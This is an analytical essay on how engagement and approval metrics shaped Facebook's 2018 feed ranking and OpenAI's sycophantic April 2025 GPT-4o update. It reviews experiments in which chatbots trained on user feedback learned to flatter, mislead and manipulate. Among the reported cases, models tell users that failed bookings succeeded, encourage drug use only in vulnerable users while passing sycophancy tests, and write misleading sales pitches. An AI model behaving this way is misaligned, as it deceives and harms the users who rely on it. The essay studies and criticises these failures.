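*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI service that can earn money from advertising or subscriptions. For each query, it compares the policy that maximises the service's revenue with the one that maximises welfare, defined as the service's payoff plus the user's benefit. The two policies must agree whenever the advertising design is better for both revenue and welfare, or worse for both. In the model, the user's benefit is a separate quantity that affects neither the user's behaviour nor the revenue, so the revenue-maximising policy takes no account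 of it. Welfare also excludes everyone except the service and its user, so the two policies could agree on an answer that harms somebody else.

Products meet these conditions to different degrees. A company that pays for a coding assistant can test whether the code works, compare the cost with the time saved, and cancel at the end of the month. The developer's interests and the customer's are then fairly close, although faulty code may still hurt the customer's own clients. Those interests can be much further apart with a free companion app for lonely people. Users may not notice that they are becoming dependent on it, or may notice and find it hard to stop, and the developer's metric counts every extra hour they spend on it as a success.

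## Retention as the objective: Facebook's feed and ChatGPT

A company that wants people to keep coming back has to turn that wish into an objective for a model, usually in five steps. Executives set a goal, such as reversing a fall in use. Staff choose a metric to represent the goal. Engineers build the metric into the model through the weights in a ranking formula or the training data. They test the new version on a sample of users in an A/B test, and somebody decides whether to launch it. Once launched, it stays in use until somebody decides to change it.

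People could choose differently at every step, but as the work goes on, their choices look less and less like choices about users' welfare. A manager who approves a launch may see only a chart of returning users, a metric that someone may have chosen years earlier. Leaked documents and interviews with employees show most of this process for Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed and OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

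### How Facebook turned a fall in use into a formula

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and the number of original personal posts had been falling for longer. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), quotes a data scientist who later admitted that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams' best guess was that video and other professional content had crowded out posts by friends. Some staff feared that users might eventually leave. Gizmodo noted, when it published some of the internal documents, that Facebook's owner, now called Meta, has for years warned investors that lower engagement could significantly harm its revenue.

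In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research that found passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. An employee in an internal training video also gave a commercial reason, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. At this stage, the company seems to have believed that the same change would help both its users and its business.

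The staff had little more than a month to build the metric. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes their work using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American regulators and Congress. The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The points therefore partly reflected how well each kind of interaction kept people posting.

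For the first half of 2018, the points were:

- 1 for a like;
- 5 for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare without any text;
- 15 for a reply to an event invitation, although Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for this one;
- 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, which for a comment meant at least five different words or similar units of text.

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

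Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes from close friends, which earns it 100 points. A political post gets 10 angry reactions (50 points) and starts a quarrel with 10 comments of five words or more (300 points), for a total of 350. Even if everyone involved were a stranger, the multiplier of 0.3 would leave the political post with 105 points, more than the photograph.

The formula did not account for whether a comment was kind. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's research appeared quite limited, since the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The survey also found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff could have used this finding to keep the weight on reshares low,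 but they gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words attached.

A Facebook spokeswoman said that the company tested three strengths of the new ranking on some of its users before the launch. Such a test can show whether people comment more, but it is much less able to show how publishers and political parties will behave. They had little reason to adapt until the new ranking applied to everyone, rather than to a small fraction of their audience.

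Facebook's own tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds among the things that rose. The two findings on time may cover different periods or different parts of the product.

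### What Facebook's researchers reported

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care struggled to find readers.

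Peretti had an interest in the matter, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and upsetting news might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. The researcher nevertheless concluded that the financial incentives Facebook had created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission", and compared the feed to fast food, which sells well until people connect it with obesity.

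In April 2019, two researchers reported what European political parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties that campaign nastily have good reason to blame an algorithm, so these accounts deserve some skepticism. Still, publishers and parties with different interests described the same incentive.

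Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article on the same disclosures. A colleague had earlier warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and was told "It's possible."

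Some employees defended anger, which can be important to a protest movement against a corrupt government. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded people for posting divisive material. This could be true even if the ranking had little effect on how divided a country was. Evidence on that effect has to come from controlled experiments.

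### The fixes that Facebook adopted and declined

Facebook's researchers proposed two main kinds of fix. One was to lower the value of emoji reactions. The other was to reduce what staff called "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would share or comment on further along a chain of reshares. Researchers targeted this boost because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

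| Date | Proposal | Decision | Reason given | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | Demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions | Adopted, to an unclear extent | To reduce harmful content | Merrill and Oremus |
| July 2019 onwards | Cut several reactions to the value of a like, or to nothing | Declined for worldwide use | Caution about treating emotions differently | Merrill and Oremus |
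| Spring 2020 | Reduce the downstream boost for civic and health posts | Adopted | Early tests reduced the spread of false content | Hagey and Horwitz |
| April 2020 | Extend that change to other posts | Declined for broad use | Possible loss of MSI | Hagey and Horwitz |
| September 2020 | Give the angry reaction no weight | Adopted | Users disliked receiving it | Merrill and Oremus |

The April 2020 decision is the best evidence that Facebook put its metric ahead of a remedy. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals and then wrote to colleagues about the meeting. By her account, he was open to testing the broader change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Zuckerberg had the authority to change the formula, and he made the fix depend on the metric it was meant to correct. This is one employee's account,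 but she wrote it at the time, for people who would have to act on it.

The July 2019 decision is different because the reason a staff member later recorded was reluctance to distinguish between emotions, though commercial caution may have played a part. A company might well hesitate to value sadness more than anger. When Facebook eventually gave "love" and "sad" two points each and "angry" none, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. According to one document, users' activity did not change. Facebook had kept a harmful weight for more than a year after the first proposal to cut it, and may have gained nothing by the delay.

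Other safeguards failed for technical reasons. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems flagged as harmful, which normally pushed it far down the feed. But Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored in the hundreds, but a few could reach a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

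Facebook acted faster when the metric it cared about fell. In April 2018, it found that the new ranking was reducing the number of Android users in India who opened the app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it would mix MSI with more video. The comparison is a little unfair, since everyone at Facebook could agree on what a lost user was, and "toxic" is harder to define, but it does show that the company could adjust the formula within months of finding a problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this pattern, in which a company attends to whatever it can easily measure.

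In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the Journal's account of the company's motives. He called it "just plain false" that Facebook does research and then systematically ignores inconvenient findings. He argued that journalists had quoted selectively, that researchers raise many ideas, and that some fixes involve trade-offs that make them not worth adopting. Facebook did adopt some fixes, which is evidence against the claim that it always ignored its researchers. But Clegg does not discuss the April 2020 meeting, where the recorded trade-off was with engagement.

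On the three-way test, the increase in divisive content was probably unforeseen when Facebook launched the change in January 2018. The company had surveyed users and run tests, and its chief executive expected people to be better off. Facebook knew about the increase by April 2020 at the latest, when Zuckerberg declined to launch the broader fix if it would materially reduce MSI. One could argue for an earlier date based on Peretti's email to a senior official and the internal study that followed it. Once it knew, Facebook tolerated the harm where it had no remedy in place. After spring 2020, this was mostly content outside the civic and health categories.

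There is much less reason to think that Facebook wanted the harm. Haugen told the British Parliament that anger and hate were the easiest way to grow on Facebook, and comments in a quarrel did earn points in the ranking formula. But the reporting describes no document showing that anyone chose a weight to make people angry, and removing the angry reaction from the formula apparently did not reduce user activity.

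### How OpenAI chose a more agreeable ChatGPT

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and did not originally measure success by how many people used its work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) trace how this changed in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

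Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

An OpenAI strategy document from the end of 2024, which emerged in an antitrust case against Google, describes a plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that knows the user and understands what they care about, Futurism reported. That goal does not require flattery. Such an assistant would have to be useful, and people do return to useful products. The trouble began when staff treated return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

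OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on its users' approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. This resembles ordinary RLHF, except that the people choosing between the answers were also the people the answers might flatter. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger's business plan has less reason to prefer the one that calls the plan brilliant.

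For the April 2025 update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave each candidate what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

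OpenAI released HH anyway, on Friday 25 April. The article does not identify who made the final decision, although Turley was overseeing the update. Model Behavior was worried that HH flattered people, and the A/B results could not rule this out, because a flattering model would do well in a test of whether people liked it. The results still carried more weight than the objection, understandably, since they came from real users and the objection came from the impressions of a few colleagues.

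OpenAI could have chosen differently well before that Friday. It had already listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid, but it had no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Such a test might have kept HH out of the final few candidates. Without one, the only people who could catch the problem had just their own judgement to weigh against the numbers.

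### The rollback, and the model that OpenAI went back to

Users noticed within hours. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH and return to GG, a version from late March. Staff later examined HH and concluded that the training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. In August, the company said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

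The newsletter jasmi.news presents ChatGPT's sycophancy as less surprising than many AI safety researchers found it. It argues that product companies routinely run A/B tests and ship whatever improves the metrics they care about, such as thumbs-up ratings, if they see no obvious side effects, and that OpenAI's post-mortem basically confirmed this had happened. On this view, sycophancy was an alignment problem that came from conflicts between product goals and safety, and between what people say they want and what they click on. The problem was not inside the model, because OpenAI could make ChatGPT less obsequious and eventually did.

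This seems right about the cause, but HH was also partly a specification error. OpenAI did not want a model that praised soggy cereal, and it withdrew HH within two days despite its successful A/B result. An embarrassing product can also be bad for business, so we can infer little from the withdrawal about whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly on a harm that users enjoyed.

GG is a better case for judging that. Soon after the withdrawal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG as the default model to preserve its improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these cannot show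 how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Families are arguing in court that the company is responsible.

The result of the three-way test depends on the harm and the date. According to the employees, the team OpenAI had assigned to judge the chatbot's tone warned about the flattery in HH, and the company launched it anyway. If so, OpenAI foresaw the flattery and tolerated it, though only for a weekend. This classification depends on anonymous sources, but their accounts fit OpenAI's public admission that the update was too agreeable.

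The mental health crises are harder to classify. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, has confirmed that they put the behaviour "on our radar". The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. On this evidence, OpenAI had begun to investigate a warning but did not know how large the problem was.

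Some people at OpenAI had anticipated the danger much earlier. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using one of OpenAI's language models, and many of its customers fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. She said in an interview that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her colleagues disagreed about how much freedom adults should have, and Replika and OpenAI eventually parted ways. This general warning about a type of product made OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test harder to excuse, though it did not predict how GPT-4o would behave in 2025.

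OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic by the time Altman admitted it. It left GG in place while it worked on a replacement, and in August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A company may reasonably need a few months to build a safer model, but during those months OpenAI tolerated a known fault, and it gained better performance in science and coding rather than retention.

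HH did better in the A/B test partly because it flattered people, so OpenAI did gain returning users from the behaviour that caused the concern. This puts OpenAI closer to Critch and Russell's fictional X-corp than Facebook was with its angry emoji. But the reporting does not describe anyone at OpenAI choosing HH for its flattery. Lawyers for users and their families allege that engagement came ahead of safety in GPT-4o. The employees' accounts support the weaker claim that decision-makers trusted good test results despite a warning.

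### Whether returning users show that a product is useful

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI says its goal is not to hold people's attention. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also announced break reminders for long sessions. But it says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it treats their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

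These statements are consistent. Someone who gets a quick answer and closes the app may well come back the next day with another question, and a chatbot that wastes people's time may lose them. For much of what people do with ChatGPT, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, the return rate is probably a fair measure of quality.

According to the four employees, people were more likely to return to HH each day, but OpenAI withdrew it within a weekend because it said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. A company cannot tell from a rise in the return rate what caused it, and the same is true of session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. OpenAI had already found, in a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may cause these outcomes, or unhappy people may use ChatGPT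 more, but in either case a company cannot assume that its heaviest users are its most satisfied.

Facebook made a similar change in 2018. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing the time people spent on Facebook and undervaluing their interactions with each other. Both companies distanced themselves from time spent, a measure that critics of social media often attack, but kept another measure of use that mattered to the business. The change was probably an improvement in both cases, but it did not give either company a way to find out whether people were better off.

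OpenAI can partly answer this objection, since it promised in the August post to better measure real-world usefulness over the long term. It has also changed who judges the answers. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that hired contractors were reading and grading real ChatGPT conversations. According to The Insider's summary of that report, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the contractors are instructed to train ChatGPT not to flatter users excessively or present itself as human. Contractors have no reason to reward flattery, since it is directed at someone else. If their grades count for more than users' own approval, OpenAI has changed the step at which HH went wrong, but the report does not establish which model the project is for or how much weight the grades carry.

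### Why GPT-4o came back, and why it went

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold and protested. Within days, Altman said that paying customers could keep the old one. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his Reddit message, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Altman also said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it.

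By this time, OpenAI knew much more than it had in April. Reports of psychotic episodes among users were public, and it had a safer model ready. It restored GPT-4o anyway, so OpenAI foresaw and tolerated the risk. In October, Altman described GPT-4o as a model that some users really loved and that was causing others harm they did not want. Because this is on the record, the restoration is easier to classify than the launch of HH.

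It is much less clear that the decision to restore GPT-4o was wrong. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and others described it as a friend or a therapist. Losing it abruptly could hurt such people. OpenAI also limited access to subscribers, which meant that far fewer people were likely to come across the model by accident. But the customers who protested were the ones most attached to it, which left them poorly placed to judge whether the attachment was good for them. Restoring the model also protected subscription revenue, so the episode cannot show whether users' wellbeing or revenue mattered more to OpenAI.

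Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Staff could meet a target like this without making ChatGPT more flattering, for example with a faster model, better search or a price cut. But the target restarts the process that led to HH, and this time the company's leaders had concluded that the problem was a lack of connection with users. At about the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. Customers could then choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly"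 or "quirky". If users ask for warmth and can turn it off, the company can more plausibly claim to be serving their wishes than it could with HH, which changed everyone's chatbot at once. The choice protects users less well if they cannot tell when warmth has led to bad advice.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that few people still used the model. Only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated at about 100,000 people and The Decoder at several hundred thousand. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials gave a further reason in internal meetings, where they said they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models.

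Both reasons could be true. People inside OpenAI had earlier credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users, and retiring it then would have hurt retention. By February, only a small group still used it, so the company could remove a model it considered risky with little effect on retention. The timing fits a company that cares about harm and also weighs the commercial cost of reducing it, as a profit-seeking firm would.

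### What an internal document found about life advice

At the end of November 2026, the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given it. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) relays the document's main findings. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of these concern conflicts with other people. The company's model behaviour group found that ChatGPT could heighten users' emotions, began analysing their problems without enough context, and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will fall in love with the user again.

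In an August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the person think it through rather than give an answer. It promised that new behaviour for such decisions would arrive soon. The internal findings describe much the same weakness that this change was meant to address. Their exact date matters because, if staff found the weakness before the new behaviour reached users, the findings are not evidence that the new behaviour failed.

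The document, which OpenAI has not published, also leaves the size of the harm open. A share of conversations is not enough to determine how many people ask for advice or what they do with the answers. If ChatGPT misinterprets a partner's text message, the user may ignore the interpretation or end the relationship. The partner could be harmed without using ChatGPT, which would make this an externality as well as a harm to the user. The underlying difficulty, as Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* notes, is that the chatbot has only one person's account of the quarrel.

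OpenAI's return-rate metric may not have caused these faults, since Anthropic found similar ones in its own chatbot, Claude. Claude sometimes saw romantic interest in ordinary exchanges and confidently called users' partners toxic or narcissistic. According to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos*, it agreed too readily with the user in about one in four conversations about relationships. Training on human approval could produce such faults in any chatbot, whatever its developer hopes to gain. But a developer that is rewarded for returning users still has less reason to fix them.

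OpenAI responded that it had worked with mental health experts to build a test of how new versions handle difficult questions about relationships. It had introduced MentalHealthBench in September 2026, developed with help from more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. The test checks whether the chatbot asks for enough information, respects the user's right to decide, and recognises when someone needs professional help. OpenAI had no comparable test for sycophancy when it launched HH.

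For now, the faults in the document fall between unforeseen and tolerated. OpenAI's staff identified them, so the company can no longer claim to be unaware, but it has started on a remedy. Whether the faults count as tolerated will depend on what OpenAI does when a version scores better on the new test but fewer users return each day.

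## What experiments show about training for approval, engagement and sales

Documents and interviews can establish what a company measured and whether anyone objected. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect, since nobody can rerun April 2025 with a different metric to see whether ChatGPT would have flattered people less. Researchers can make such comparisons on a smaller scale. Some train a model to win approval, attention or sales and check how its behaviour changes. Others give people either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one, then compare what the two groups decide and whether they want to use it again.

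### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) openly aimed to make the chatbots more engaging so that more users would return.

The team left the chatbot itself unchanged and trained a second, smaller model to predict how a user would react to a reply. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The training data came from people's normal use of the app. The team trained three versions of the second model. The first counted a reply as a success if the user kept talking, the second if the user didn't press a button to get a different reply, and the third only if both were true.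 The team tested all three on new users for 30 days, against the same chatbot without the second model.

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three versions brought more people back, but the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. People ask for a different reply when they dislike the one they got, so avoiding replies they dislike presumably improved the product in a way they noticed. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that return visits are a better sign of usefulness than time spent.

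Higher retention does not show whether people were glad they came back, and Irvine and colleagues did not measure well-being, dependence or any kind of harm. Their chatbot used GPT-J, a model from 2021, and the paper is rough, with an "X" in place of a few minor results. The main result is still hard to dismiss because it comes from live tests on thousands of real users. A developer that could raise retention by almost a third just by filtering replies for engagement had a strong commercial reason to do so.

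### Pleasing simulated users

Studying harm is easier if no real person has to suffer it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They collected ratings on its conversations, trained it towards the replies that earned a thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They did this in four settings:

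- a user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and likes replies that support it;
- a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it;
- a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking;
- a user asks a political question in a way that gives away their own opinion.

Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, and the booking chatbot was telling people that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot that gave advice on smoking learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking. Nobody had instructed the model to do this. Its replies varied slightly at random, and training strengthened the ones users liked.

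Because it seems unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for endorsing a drug habit, Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did so and the rest preferred sound advice. The background information on the 2% implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and behaved properly with the other 98%, since this earned the most approval. The result held even when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

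A developer might not notice the harmful behaviour, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In the 2% version, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also tried having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. It stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

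Language models played the users in these experiments, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had set them up to, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Real people might withdraw their approval when the ticket never arrives. The experiment shows what training does if such feedback exists, but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users giving such feedback is enough, as long as the model can recognise them. They repeated the main experiment with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and got similar results. They also point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers.

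A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will grade its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. When users do the grading, their messages reveal who they are and what they want to hear, so the model can learn to tailor its tricks to each user.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

Companies can also train models to beat competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. Two versions of each message competed for an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a written biography.

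El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write more messages like the ones the audience preferred. In one of their two methods, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception and other problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's in 55.9% of contests.

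| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

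False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The headline percentages make these changes sound larger than they are. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, from 2.28% to 2.60%. Over the 1,024 products in the test, that is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. Their abstract pairs this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much larger, from roughly 17 posts to 49.

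The evidence that models must deceive to succeed is patchy, because those that gained most did not consistently become the most deceptive. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. El and Zou accept that populism can reflect what the public really thinks, so counting it as a harm is debatable.

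El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version over the original in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. So a model can learn from simulated customers how to persuade real ones. But El and Zou did not test whether the misleading pitches were the persuasive ones, or what buyers would do when they found that the case was not silicone. They suggest that real users might penalise fabrications that a simulated audience can't detect, which would give honest sellers some protection.

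Together with the work of Williams and colleagues, these results are good evidence that training on a commercial signal can produce deception that nobody asked for. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in products, because the models were small and are now old, and a large developer would run many more checks before release. But it would also optimise for much longer, on feedback from millions of people.

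### What people click on and what they say they want

Facebook's researchers suspected that their ranking formula favoured divisive posts, but their only evidence was correlations and complaints from political parties. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made a better comparison on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet or linger. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

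The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Reading them made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, people did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

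Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention and that a pleasant feed should bring people back. But readers reported more of all four emotions the study measured, including happiness, so it is hard to call the feed simply unpleasant.

The researchers also built a feed from the tweets that each person said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more opinions that the reader already shared. Replacing clicks with stated preferences might therefore reduce one social harm and worsen another.

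Unlike the simulations, this study used real people and a working product. But the researchers compared Twitter's finished algorithm with a plain chronological list rather than varying the algorithm's objective, so some of the difference could come from features unrelated to engagement. The effect on people's feelings about their opponents was modest, and the researchers measured it right after people finished reading, so we can't tell if it lasts.

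### Flattery, quarrels and economic decisions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how a sycophantic chatbot affects people who consult it about a conflict with someone else. Compared with people whose chatbot was designed to avoid sycophancy, those with the sycophantic one were 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 0.51 points higher. People who were one point more favourable to AI in general also rated their likelihood of return higher, but by slightly less than 0.51 points.

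These results are what one would expect if flattery harms people and they reward it anyway. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot. But the study measured what participants said they would do, not whether they apologised or used the chatbot again. Some participants may also have been in the right. A chatbot that pushed back against everyone could lead blameless people to apologise, and this would count as an improvement on the study's measures.

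Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one does not show whether either is worse than having no chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* raises this further problem and includes a group without a chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or how to forecast a company's earnings. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided right away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

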